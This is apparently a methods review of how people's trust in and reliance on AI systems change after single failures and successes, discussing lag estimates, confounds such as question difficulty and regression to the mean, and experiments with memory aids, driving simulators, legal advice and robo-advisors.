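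The method also assumes that overlapping effects add up and that the gap between events does not change the reaction to them. This is doubtful for trust, because two failures close together may convince a user that the system has broken and so lower trust more than two isolated ones would. The analyst can check this by adding a term for trials that follow two failures close together.

Leaving out the earlier lags can bias the estimate of even the immediate effect. Bojinov and colleagues show that this happens in a regression with person terms and only the current event if effects carry over and events cluster in time. Failures cluster in this way when a machine breaks and stays broken.

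Some analysts add the person's previous trust or reliance to the equation. *Time-Varying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Event Studies* (2025) argues for this with economic data, because a series that changes slowly can otherwise make an event seem to have effects it did not have. But adding this term changes what the other coefficients mean. In Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurisation plant, the coefficient for the previous trial's fault is positive even though trust is still below normal at lag 1, because the rest of the effect comes through the previous trust rating. Reading that coefficient as the whole effect would wrongly suggest that a fault raises trust one trial later. When failures are randomly assigned to trials, the equation without previous trust or reliance gives the total effect at each lag directly.

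### Depth, accumulated loss and time to recovery

A list of lag effects is hard to compare between studies, so a few summary numbers are useful. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, offers three. They belong to a framework for stress tests, in which an experimenter makes an AI system less reliable and tracks how well people then do their task. Liu divides performance at each point by performance before the change, so that 1 means no loss, and calculates:

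- **depth**, which is 1 minus the lowest relative performance;
- **accumulated loss**, which is the average shortfall below 1 over the observation period, counting anything above 1 as no shortfall;
- **time to recovery**, which is how long people take to make a lasting return to a chosen share of their earlier performance, such as 90 per cent.

In the invented example, the lowest reliance is 52 per cent and the normal level is 70 per cent, so the depth is 18 ÷ 70, or 0.26. The accumulated loss is 35 ÷ 70 ÷ 5, or 0.10. Reliance recovers to 90 per cent of normal, which is 63 per cent, at lag 3.

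Liu applied the measures to a chess experiment that Chong and colleagues published in 2022. Participants chose moves with an AI's help over 30 trials. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent after trial 20. These participants made advantageous moves on 69.6 per cent of trials 11 to 20, 20.8 per cent of trials 21 to 25 and 32.8 per cent of trials 26 to 30. Relative to trials 11 to 20, their performance was 0.30 and then 0.47, which gives a depth of 0.70 and an accumulated loss of about 0.62. Of the 48 participants whose earlier performance was high enough for a meaningful ratio, only 8.3 per cent returned to 90 per cent of that level in the last five trials. The moves participants chose before seeing the AI's advice showed little sign of the same decline.

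These figures measure task performance, not trust. The two could even move in opposite directions, because a user who stopped trusting the AI as soon as it deteriorated would have followed less bad advice, and their performance would have dropped less. The AI also stayed unreliable to the end, so the partial recovery reflects people adapting to an unreliable system, whereas a local effect fades as people return to using a reliable one.

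The same arithmetic works for reliance. Each summary has a weakness, however. Accumulated loss depends on how many trials are observed, and the loss in the invented example would be 0.05 with ten trials instead of five. Time to recovery depends on the threshold, and a permanent drop from 70 to 63 per cent would count as recovered from the start.

Depth and accumulated loss also exceed zero when a failure has no effect, because depth uses only the lowest estimate and accumulated loss leaves out the high ones. Suppose each of the five estimates has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 7 points. Depth would then average about 0.12 and accumulated loss about 0.04, even with no effect. Calculating the same summaries for people who saw no failure shows how much of each is noise. The plain sum of the lag effects does not have this bias, because positive and negative errors tend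 to cancel.

### Apparent effects that the failure did not cause

Systems tend to fail on hard questions, and hard questions can also change how people treat advice. If hard questions come in runs, users will often face another one just after a failure. Suppose people follow advice on 75 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones, whatever the system has just done. If 60 per cent of the questions after a failure are hard, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere, average reliance will be 66 per cent after failures and 72 per cent otherwise, a 6-point difference due only to question order. Question order can also make reliance look higher after failures, since people who are unsure of their own answer may lean more on the system. In either case, the apparent effect shrinks when the analyst adds the difficulty term, and it also appears among people who got the same questions without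 seeing a failure.

Liu describes an experiment in which 258 people planned trips with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, people's final accuracy differed widely with the complexity of the task (p < .001). But much of that difference was already present in their first answers, and after Liu adjusted for those, the evidence for an effect of complexity was weak (p = .119). Researchers can therefore use the first answers in a two-step trial to check how difficult the questions of interest are.

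An experimenter can also vary errors and difficulty independently. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) did this and measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids differed by only one or two cents depending on whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks. However, each bid reflects all the errors together, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of an error at each lag separately.

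Regression to the mean is another source of false effects. Ratings vary by chance, and a more ordinary rating usually follows an unusually low one. Suppose a user's ratings vary around 7, and 40 per cent of any departure from 7 carries over to the next trial. After a chance dip to 5, we would expect ratings of about 6.2 and then 6.7, which looks just like a fading local effect. An analyst who selects failures that preceded a sharp drop in trust will find many such recoveries. If regression to the mean explains them, trust should return just as quickly after equally deep dips with no failure nearby.

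The choice of baseline can create a similar error. People usually respond more slowly after making a mistake in a speeded task, and some researchers measure this slowing against the trial just before the mistake. Pfister and Foerster (2021), in *How to measure post-error slowing*, found that people tend to be unusually fast on that trial, so it makes a poor baseline. In two datasets, the slowing was 24.6 and 25.5 milliseconds when measured against ordinary correct trials, but 29.3 and 37.2 milliseconds when measured against the trial before the mistake. Pfister and Foerster suggest going back about four trials instead. In a trust experiment, the measured drop in trust would be inflated in the same way if the program triggered a failure whenever a user's rating went above 8, because many of those ratings would have fallen anyway.

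Looking at earlier trials does not always show whether an event caused the change that followed it. In the experiments in *People are more error-prone after committing an error* (2024), accuracy was the only available measure. Errors came in clusters, so accuracy was bound to be lower before and after any error. This made it hard to rule out lapses of attention lasting several trials. An analyst would have the same difficulty if the event was a user disagreeing with an AI and the outcome was whether the user disagreed again.

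Stable differences between people can look like carry-over as well. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at 160 faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants never learned the correct answers, so the researchers picked out trials on which the AI would have seemed obviously wrong. On these trials, a participant was at least 90 per cent sure, the AI contradicted them and they barely changed their estimate. On the next trial, participants revised their estimate in 10.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.0 per cent at other times.

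That looks like an 11-point effect at lag 1. But the definition counts only trials on which the participant ignored the advice, so people who usually ignore advice supply more of the events. When Kovach and colleagues controlled for the person, the round and the participant's initial estimate together with the AI's recommendation, the gap fell to 0.7 points (p = .184). People did move slightly less towards the advice (p = .021), so a small discouraging effect remains possible. Comparing other trials can also reveal a stable difference between people, because the gap would be about as large ten trials after the event, or on the trial before it.

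A user's decision to check can create the same kind of error. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence behind an AI's advice tended to report less willingness to rely on it. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If only people who check see a failure, the group that sees it started with less trust.

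The bias can be large. Suppose half of all users are wary and follow advice 50 per cent of the time, while the rest are easygoing and follow it 80 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the wary users but only 10 per cent of the easygoing ones check a wrong answer, those who saw the failure will follow advice 54 per cent of the time and the others 71 per cent, even if the failure changed nobody's behaviour. In real data, the gap would also appear before the failure and among people who checked and found a correct answer. Comparing only people who checked removes much of the bias, but showing the outcome to people chosen at random is safest.

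### Successive trust ratings in 20 legal cases

Many studies report that trust on one trial predicts trust on the next, which is easy to mistake for evidence of a local effect. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with an AI's advice. The experiment varied the AI's accuracy and whether its explanations were human-like. People trusted the more accurate AI more, and their trust in it grew over the session.

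In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr and colleagues (2024) examined how far experience in earlier trials could explain trust and reliance in later ones. Participants estimated each sentence first without the advice and then with it. Trust in later trials correlated with trust in earlier trials and with each person's cumulative trust over all earlier trials. Earlier trust also predicted later reliance, and earlier reliance predicted later trust. A replication gave comparable results.

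Carry-over would produce such correlations, but so would stable differences between people. If half of the participants always gave ratings around 8 and the other half around 4, with random variation of about one point each time, the correlation between successive ratings across all participants would be .80, even though no rating influenced the next. The average of a person's previous ten ratings would predict the next one even better, with a correlation of about .88, because averaging removes much of the random variation. A correlation with cumulative trust is therefore not strong evidence of carry-over either.

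One way to separate the two is a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models*, a 2021 methods paper, explains that the model gives each person their own stable level and then uses only departures from it. Researchers can then test whether a user who trusts the AI more than usual on one trial also trusts or follows it more than usual on the next.

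Even this model can find false effects of one variable on another when a slowly changing state affects both, as *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders*, a 2025 reanalysis of research on mental health, points out. In the legal task, a participant who became tired halfway through might lower their ratings and also stop adjusting their sentences. Trust and reliance would then seem to affect each other, even though tiredness caused both changes.

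Even if trust genuinely carries over from one trial to the next, this does not show that a failure changes trust, because the correlation between ratings includes every pair of neighbouring trials, whatever the AI did on them. To find the local effect in a session of 20 cases, an analyst would have to identify the trials on which participants saw that the advice was wrong, and compare their later trust with trust at the same positions after good advice. Assigning participants to a more or less accurate AI does not provide that comparison, because it varies accuracy over the whole session. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a December 2025 dissertation that continues this research, includes an experiment closer to the question, in which the AI made its errors either early or late in a series of legal decisions.

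### Real effects that the estimate misses

Users who trust a system a great deal may already be at the top of the rating scale. For example, a user's trust might be 11.5 if the scale went beyond 10. Suppose a failure leaves it 3 points lower at first, then 1.5 and 0.75 points lower on the next two trials. The true values are 8.5, 10 and 10.75, but the user can only report 8.5, 10 and 10. Without the failure, they would have reported 10 each time, so the measured effects are −1.5, 0 and 0. The ceiling halves the measured initial drop and makes the recovery look complete one trial later.

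The effect of a visible pass is even harder to detect when reliance is already near its ceiling. If 96 per cent of users already follow the advice, a pass can raise reliance by at most 4 percentage points, while a failure can lower it by up to 96. An analyst might wrongly conclude that people react only to failures. The warning sign is many ratings at the maximum, with larger effects among users who started lower. Harder questions or a less reliable system would leave more room for change. Logistic regression accounts for the limits on a yes-or-no measure, but it cannot recover changes that the scale did not record.

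Overlapping events can hide an effect by distorting the baseline. In the invented example, if many baseline trials are at lag 2 after another failure, baseline reliance will be closer to 60 than to 70 per cent. With a baseline of 60 per cent, the drop at lag 1 looks like 8 points instead of 18. One sign of this problem is that the estimate grows when the analyst restricts the baseline to trials with no failure in the previous five trials.

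A flat curve may also mean that users never noticed the failure, especially if they received no feedback. The experimenter can check by asking them at the end which of the system's answers were wrong.

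## How far trust moves right after a failure or a pass

A wrong answer usually lowers trust in a system more than a right answer raises it. The most detailed measurements come from Yang and colleagues, whose 75 participants rated their trust in a memory aid after each of 40 trials. On a scale from 0 to 100, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by about four points on average, and a correct one raised it by one or two. Participants gave each rating just after learning the outcome, so these are changes at lag 0.

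### Trust in a memory aid

In each trial, the participant gave a first answer, received a recommendation from the aid and then gave a final answer. Each of these three could be right or wrong. Two of the eight combinations hardly ever occurred, because they required participants to abandon a first answer that matched the aid's recommendation. The table gives the average change in trust for the other six.

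| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

The fairest way to compare failures with passes is to hold the participant's own answers constant. When both answers were right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a correct one raised it by 1.2. When both were wrong, the drop was 4.2 points and the rise 1.6. The failure had the larger effect in each case (p < .001). A failure therefore left trust five or six points lower than a pass would have.

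People varied much more in their reactions to failures than to passes. The standard deviations for failures were over four points, about as large as the average drop, so some people barely reacted while others marked the aid down by eight points or more. For passes, the standard deviations were between one and two points.

After the aid failed, trust fell further if the participant's final answer was also wrong. When participants had first chosen the right picture and the aid recommended the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and 3.7 if they ignored it (p = .01). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. In their example, a computer system wrongly classes two patients as being at very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on further tests, which lead to treatment that saves his life, while the other cannot afford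 them and develops cancer. The second patient will probably trust the system less, even though it made the same mistake both times.

Another explanation is possible because participants chose whether to follow the advice. They may have followed it mostly when they already trusted the aid or were unsure of their memory, and trust that starts higher has more room to drop. A cleaner test would randomly assign whether an error had bad consequences for the participant.

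After a correct recommendation, trust rose by 1.9 points when participants switched to the right picture and by 1.6 when they stuck with the wrong one, which is not a clear difference (p = .29). Yang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid less credit than it deserves for a success.

The change in trust also depended on the participant's first answer. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's mistake, but by only 1.2 when it confirmed their answer (p < .001). A wrong recommendation that led to a wrong final answer lowered trust by 5.0 points if the participant had been right at first and by 4.2 if they had been wrong too, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .07). Yang and colleagues attribute both results to a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. Part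 of this explanation seems reasonable, because an aid that corrects a mistake has helped more than one that repeats what the user already knew.

### From single adjustments to the final rating

The adjustments did not differ significantly in size between the aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time. Yet after trial 40, average trust in the three aids was 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the less reliable aids failing more often, with each failure lowering trust by about the same amount.

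On average across the rows in the table, trust fell by about 4.3 points after each failure and rose by about 1.6 points after each pass.

| Reliability | Passes in 40 trials | Failures in 40 trials | Sum of the adjustments | Trust after trial 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28 | 12 | −7 | 56.6 |
| 80% | 32 | 8 | +17 | 73.8 |
| 90% | 36 | 4 | +40 | 81.6 |

The sums put the aids in the right order but overstate the gaps between them. They put the most reliable aid 47 points ahead of the least reliable one, when the real gap was 25, and the 80 and 90 per cent aids about 24 points apart, when their ratings differed by only 8. One likely reason is that a user whose rating is already high has little room to raise it, so further passes add less. The comparison of adjustments could easily have missed such differences, because only about 25 people used each aid.

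Adjustments of a fixed size would also give strange results in a longer session. At these values, gains and losses balance only if the aid is right about 73 per cent of the time. Trust in a less reliable aid would eventually fall to 0, and trust in a more reliable one would rise to 100. The averages therefore describe 40 trials with this aid reasonably well, but we cannot use them to predict trust after 400.

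### When the system confirms a mistake

Some failures are harder to spot than others. In a hypothetical case from one experiment, a pharmacist fills a bottle with the wrong pills and then has an AI system check it. The system may identify the pills correctly, mistake them for a third drug, or give false reassurance by reporting that they match the prescription.

In that experiment, reported in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, 35 students did 60 mental-rotation trials, choosing which of five pictures matched a reference image. They answered, saw an imperfect aid's prediction and answered again. Trust fell most after false reassurance, when the aid confirmed a wrong first answer, and these trials also had the worst final answers. It fell second most when the aid contradicted a correct first answer. As in the memory experiment, wrong advice lowered trust more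 when the final answer was also wrong, and in most cases failures moved trust more than passes did.

In Yang and colleagues' study, false reassurance lowered trust about as much as contradicting a correct answer did. Participants had only two pictures to choose from, so an aid and a participant who were both wrong had to have picked the same one, and the −4.2 in the study's table therefore measures false reassurance. When the aid contradicted a correct answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant gave in and 3.7 if they did not. The number of options may explain why false reassurance did more damage in the mental-rotation task. An aid's agreement is more convincing when it could have picked any of five pictures, and the user may feel more let down on learning that both were wrong.

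A trial with false reassurance also looks normal to the user until the feedback arrives, so without feedback the user would probably not notice the failure. An analyst who looks for failures only among trials on which the user and the aid disagreed would miss it.

### Why failures weigh more than passes

Even a rational, unbiased user would react more strongly to a system's failures than to its successes if they expected it to be right more often than wrong. Suppose a user judges an aid only by its record, and it has succeeded on 16 of 20 trials. Another success raises the observed rate from 80 to 81 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 76 per cent. The failure has four times the effect because the user had less reason to expect it.

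In the memory experiment, the average failure moved trust about 2.7 times as far as the average pass. If a user's trust simply matched the aid's success rate so far, a failure would move it 2.3 times as far as a pass after 14 successes in 20 trials, and nine times as far after 18. The imbalance is therefore about what we would expect from a rational user of a moderately reliable aid. Two details fit this explanation less well. The imbalance should have been much greater for the 90 per cent aid than for the 70 per cent one, but Yang and colleagues found no such difference. A user who tracked only the success rate would also have lost the same amount of trust whether or not the error did any harm.

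Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared how people and a rational learner update their estimates of an AI's reliability. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI for ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Before each task, they had also said what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer. The researchers used these replies, or a standard assumption where the replies were inconsistent, to calculate how far a rational learner would move each estimate. On average, participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far.

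That average combines two very different kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data and found that 67.3 per cent of the estimates did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved almost as far as the rational calculation required. This comparison makes people look more rational than they were, because it leaves out every trial on which they did not react. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly but rounded the change away. Still, experimenters should report how many ratings changed as well as the average change. If trust ratings follow the same pattern, an average drop of four points could mean that one person in three lowered their rating by 12 points and nobody else changed theirs.

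The reanalysis also supports an explanation based on surprise. Participants were more likely to change their estimate when an outcome was further from what they expected. For someone who expects an AI to be right 80 per cent of the time, a failure is much further from that expectation than a pass.

Trust might have dropped sharply in the pasteurisation plant because faults there were rare and therefore surprising. But Yang and colleagues' least reliable aid failed on three trials in ten, and they found no sign that its failures affected trust less, so a failure can outweigh a pass even when a system is not almost perfect.

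Trust may fall most after the first failure. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a November 2026 paper on robots, cites an experiment in which this happened, with smaller drops after later failures. A rational learner would behave similarly, because each new event matters less as the record grows. A failure after four successes in five trials lowers the observed success rate from 80 to 67 per cent, while a failure after 32 successes in 40 lowers it only from 80 to 78 per cent.

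How much experience people have with a system may also help explain why some experiments find much larger changes than Yang and colleagues did. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people rated their trust in a robot at 65.3 after only reading about it. Trust rose to 76.5 when the robot delivered some material and displayed a happy face, then dropped to 57.0 when it failed. People had almost no experience of the robot when their trust changed by these 11.2 and 19.5 points. They were also watching a physical machine that displayed emotions, so the difference from the memory aid results may have several causes.

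A second failure by the robot, in a different task, lowered trust by 20.1 points, slightly more than the first. Perhaps people treated the new task as a fresh start. Results from Biswas and colleagues suggest the fresh start is only partial. When participants finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks.

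The consequences of a failure seem to add to the loss of trust without being its main cause. In the memory experiment, a wrong final answer could reduce the participant's bonus. Participants who ignored bad advice and answered correctly still lowered their trust by 3.7 points, three times as much as they raised it when both the recommendation and their answer were correct. Following the bad advice increased the drop by only 1.3 points. Participants stood to lose a few dollars at most, so consequences could matter much more in medicine or aviation.

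### Surprising errors by generative AI

If failures reduce trust more when they are surprising, a mistake on an easy task should reduce it more than one on a hard task. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, published in April 2026, tested this with 577 people. Each participant watched a generative AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on either the simplest or the most complex one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing they would earn 50 cents each time it succeeded.

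Bids fell as the number of errors rose, but hardly depended on whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. Chance could explain the small difference (p = .16). The researchers had expected a larger gap, because earlier studies had found that people judge errors on easy items more harshly. After five errors, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid less if the errors had been on easy diagrams. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result would make sense if people who follow AI more closely already know that it can fail at simple things.

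The design may also have made the errors on easy diagrams less surprising. The diagrams appeared from easiest to hardest or the reverse, so these errors came one after another. After two or three failures in a row, a participant would probably expect another. Participants also bid after seeing all ten diagrams, when any surprise at a single error might have worn off.

The bids changed less than the tool's record justified. A participant who took the record at face value and wanted only to maximise average winnings would bid 45 cents after one error in ten, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. Between one error and five, that bid falls by 20 cents, but the actual bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool. Even so, the small change resembles the cautious updating that Biswas and colleagues found, and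 participants showed no sign of abandoning the tool after a few errors.

### Whether people forgive other people more easily

Much of the earlier research on reactions to errors compared algorithms with human advisers. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in a statistical forecasting algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

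Algorithm aversion in this sense means that trust in an algorithm falls further after a failure than trust in a person would, so a study without a human comparison cannot demonstrate it. A single choice made after a series of forecasts also cannot show how much any one error changed trust.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, measured reactions over successive trials and found no algorithm aversion at first. Their participants managed flood protection beside an imaginary river and forecast the water level in ten two-step rounds. Half believed their advice came from an algorithm and half believed it came from a human expert, although the numbers were identical. The advice in round 1 was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30 per cent of their tokens, but all later advice was good.

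The change in weight of advice from round 1 to round 2 differed by only 0.007 between the algorithm and expert groups. But only 87 people remained in the analysis, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to +0.28. The average weight of advice was 0.36, so the data don't rule out even a large difference between algorithm and expert. Over the remaining rounds, use of the algorithm's advice grew more than use of the expert's.

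The screen showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have softened the immediate reaction by letting participants see that one bad forecast was unusual. The measure may also have understated the reaction. The researchers calculated weight of advice from absolute distances, so a participant who was put off enough to move away from the advice would count as having used it. The study also had no group that received good advice in round 1, so it compares reactions to an algorithm and a person but doesn't measure the immediate effect of the error for either.

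In one robot experiment, trust rose after a block of trials that contained failures, which seems to contradict the usual pattern. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, asked 42 people to predict which of six coloured squares a robot arm was moving towards. For two groups, eyes or arrows on the robot's display pointed to the target, while the third group saw a blank display. In the second of three blocks, the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square on two of the 14 trials. Trust fell after the first block, which had no such errors, then rose after the second (p = .008) and again after the third.

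This is weak evidence that failures can raise trust. Trust followed the same pattern in the group with the blank display, which saw no misleading eyes or arrows. Only 9 of the 28 people in the other groups noticed the errors. Some participants mistook the arm's normal movements for a malfunction because it did not move in a straight line. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch suggest that people lost trust when they first saw these odd movements and regained it as they got used to them. Participants rated their trust only at the end of each block, and six normal trials followed the two errors, so a brief drop among those who noticed the errors could have disappeared by then.

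### When a system passes

Passes are harder to study than failures because each pass usually changes trust only slightly. In the memory experiment, the changes of 1.2 to 1.9 points were detectable only because each person gave dozens of ratings. A more striking success, or one that settles a question the user cares about, might have a larger effect.

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of pass in an online experiment with 520 people. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. Three groups had a robo-advisor, an automated investment adviser. One group received no information about its quality, one read that an outside agency had certified it, and one read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. Such a proof, called formal verification, covers every possible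 input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

Formal verification did not increase trust. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.04 for the verified robo-advisor, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.16 for the one without any quality information. These differences were well within what chance could produce. People with the verified advisor felt they had a clearer idea of how it worked, which suggests they had not overlooked the information. They also invested slightly more, on average €56,020 against €51,673 for the advisor without quality information, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

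A message set five years later in the story had a much stronger effect. Half of the participants read that their investment had gained 10 per cent a year, and half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. We calculate from the published averages and effect size that trust rose from 3.1 to about 3.5 after a gain and fell to about 2.5 after a loss. The message attributed the result to the market as well as the adviser's strategy, so the outcome was only partly evidence of the adviser's quality. Having a verified or certified adviser did not clearly change how people reacted to the loss.

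Tausch and colleagues consider this a problem because a proof is better evidence of an adviser's quality than one investment result. But the proof in their scenario concerned whether the adviser respected the client's goals and attitude to risk. It could not guarantee a profit, so people who cared mainly about profit had some reason to give it little weight. The money was also imaginary, and the materials explained formal verification only briefly. People with real savings at stake, or professionals who understand what a proof covers, might respond differently.

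*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports a Helsinki experiment on whether the order of successes and failures matters. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed responses from 810. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided each time whether to count on the next outcome being a success. All groups saw the same sequences, but one group believed they came from an AI model predicting share prices, another from a human making the same predictions, and a third from rolls of a die.

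The number of successes had a large effect. The researchers compared mostly successful sequences with the same sequences after swapping successes and failures. Participants were 56 percentage points more likely to rely on the AI after the mostly successful sequences. The difference was 61 points for the human forecaster and 30 points for the die. The AI and human groups did not differ significantly in a simple comparison, but participants reacted slightly more strongly to the human in a regression that used every decision.

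The order of the passes made much less difference. The researchers also compared sequences ending in a run of successes with the same sequences in reverse. For the AI and the human forecaster, people were about equally likely to count on the next outcome either way. In the regression, a recent run of successes by the AI made them slightly less willing to count on another. With the die, many people expected their luck to turn and were about 13 percentage points less likely to count on a success after a recent run.

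These participants did not count on the AI more after a run of recent successes, as they would have if they had reacted mainly to the latest pass. But they saw all eight outcomes at once, so they didn't have to remember any. Someone who sees the same outcomes one at a time, while relying on the AI for a real task, may give the latest ones more weight. The participants also chose only whether to count on a success, so a small change in confidence often would not have changed their choice.

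None of these experiments isolates the effect of a test question whose answer the user already knows. The diagram study comes closest, because participants saw a sketch of the correct diagram before the tool made its attempt. But all of them saw it, so we cannot tell whether a pass affects trust more when users know the answer in advance than when they learn it afterwards.

An experimenter could test whether knowing the answer beforehand affects trust by changing trial 13 of the 40-trial sequence. One group would see the correct answer before asking the AI, and another would see it only after the AI had replied. The question would be the same and the AI would be right in both groups, so any difference in trust on the following trials would come from when participants saw the answer. Repeating the comparison with a wrong reply would show whether trust falls further when participants already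 know the answer.

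## Whether the change fades, and how fast

When a system works normally again after a failure, trust usually returns, often within a few minutes or about a dozen trials. Experimenters have seen this with simulated cars, legal advice, a language model and a robotic gripper. The speed of recovery is less certain, because few of them asked about trust often enough to measure it, and fewer still had a comparison group that saw no failure. In several other experiments, trust stayed low or did not change when the system improved.

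### Swerves in a driving simulator

The closest test so far is a December 2025 experiment, *How Can I Trust You?*, in which Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek put 40 people in a simulated car that could steer and keep its speed by itself. The drivers could watch videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Eight times during each of three 15-minute drives, they reported over an intercom how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how they divided their attention between the video and the driving.

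The failures came on the third drive, when the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened near the start of the drive for half of the drivers and near the end for the others. Drivers rated their trust 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve, so the ratings could show a drop that lasted only a minute or two.

Ebinger and colleagues traced the recovery of trust in the 20 drivers whose car failed early. Their trust fell after the first swerve, but ten seconds after the second swerve it was already higher than at the previous rating, and it kept rising over the next two ratings. The second swerve therefore caused no visible drop. Perhaps drivers now knew what a swerve was like, or a small second drop was hidden by the recovery from the first.

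By the end of the drive, trust had returned to about where it began, which Ebinger and colleagues call a full recovery. That is a reasonable description of the ratings, but part of the loss may have remained. Trust in a reliable car tends to rise as people use it, and nobody did the third drive without a failure, so there is no measure of how high trust would have risen otherwise.

The drivers also watched the road more after the first swerve and then went back to their videos, without the gradual return seen in the trust ratings. The researchers measured attention in one-minute blocks that did not line up with both swerves, so they could easily have missed a gradual return that took less than a minute. They say the data cannot settle whether attention recovers faster than trust.

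Trust fell by 30.9 per cent of its previous level after an early failure and by 34.6 per cent after a late one (p = .63). The study had 20 people per group, which was enough to show that a swerve lowers trust (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the early drop is about 18 to 44 per cent) but not that timing is unimportant. The late drop was 3.7 percentage points larger, but the interval for that difference runs from 12 points smaller to 19 points larger. A study of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about 21 points or more, which is two-thirds of the drop itself. Measuring the difference to within 5 points would take about 180 people per group.

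We can also learn little about recovery from the late group because, at the speed of these drives, its drivers had under three minutes left after the second swerve, compared with about 11 minutes for the early group.

### The same question with a comparison group

Two driving-simulator experiments published in 2020 compared participants who experienced a malfunction halfway through an automated motorway drive with participants who did not, a comparison missing from the swerving-car study. The malfunction was gentler than a swerve, as the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. All participants rated their trust on a seven-point questionnaire after each overtaking manoeuvre in a series.

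We can calculate a local effect from the published averages. For each rating after the malfunction, we take the change in trust since the last rating before the malfunction and subtract the change over the same period in the group without one.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the malfunction | −0.52 | −0.58 |
| One manoeuvre later | −0.11 | −0.18 |
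| Two manoeuvres later | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Three manoeuvres later | −0.09 | 0.00 |

In both experiments, more than two-thirds of the effect had faded by the next manoeuvre. The half-life was therefore shorter than the gap between two ratings, but we can't say how much shorter. Each group had only 11 to 16 people, so chance could easily shift any of these figures by a few tenths of a point, though the pattern is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

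In the first experiment, a small part of the loss in trust probably remained one manoeuvre after the drop. Trust was then 5.74, slightly above its level of 5.69 before the malfunction, but trust in the comparison group had risen by 0.16 points in the meantime.

In the second experiment, other groups learned beforehand why the car might malfunction and what it would then do, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. In the informed group whose car later failed, trust fell by only 0.08 points, no more than in the informed group whose car kept working. The preparation seems to have prevented the drop, though we can't tell whether the explanation or the practice was responsible. Studies of recovery should therefore record what users already know about a system's faults, because informed users may not lose trust when it fails.

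### Early and late errors

These results are hard to convert into lags because driving has no separate trials. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) used separate trials in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, in which 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. The algorithm performed well overall but made errors early in the series for one group and late for the other. Trust fell significantly in both groups and returned rapidly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

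Kahr and colleagues conclude that late errors do less harm because people have had time to build trust in the system. This is plausible and agrees with evidence that the first failure often reduces trust the most. The reliance result supports it less strongly than it appears to, because a significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in the other do not establish that the drops differed. For example, if reliance fell by 10 percentage points after early errors and by 6 after late ones, with a margin of error of 8 points on each, only the first drop would be significant, yet the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

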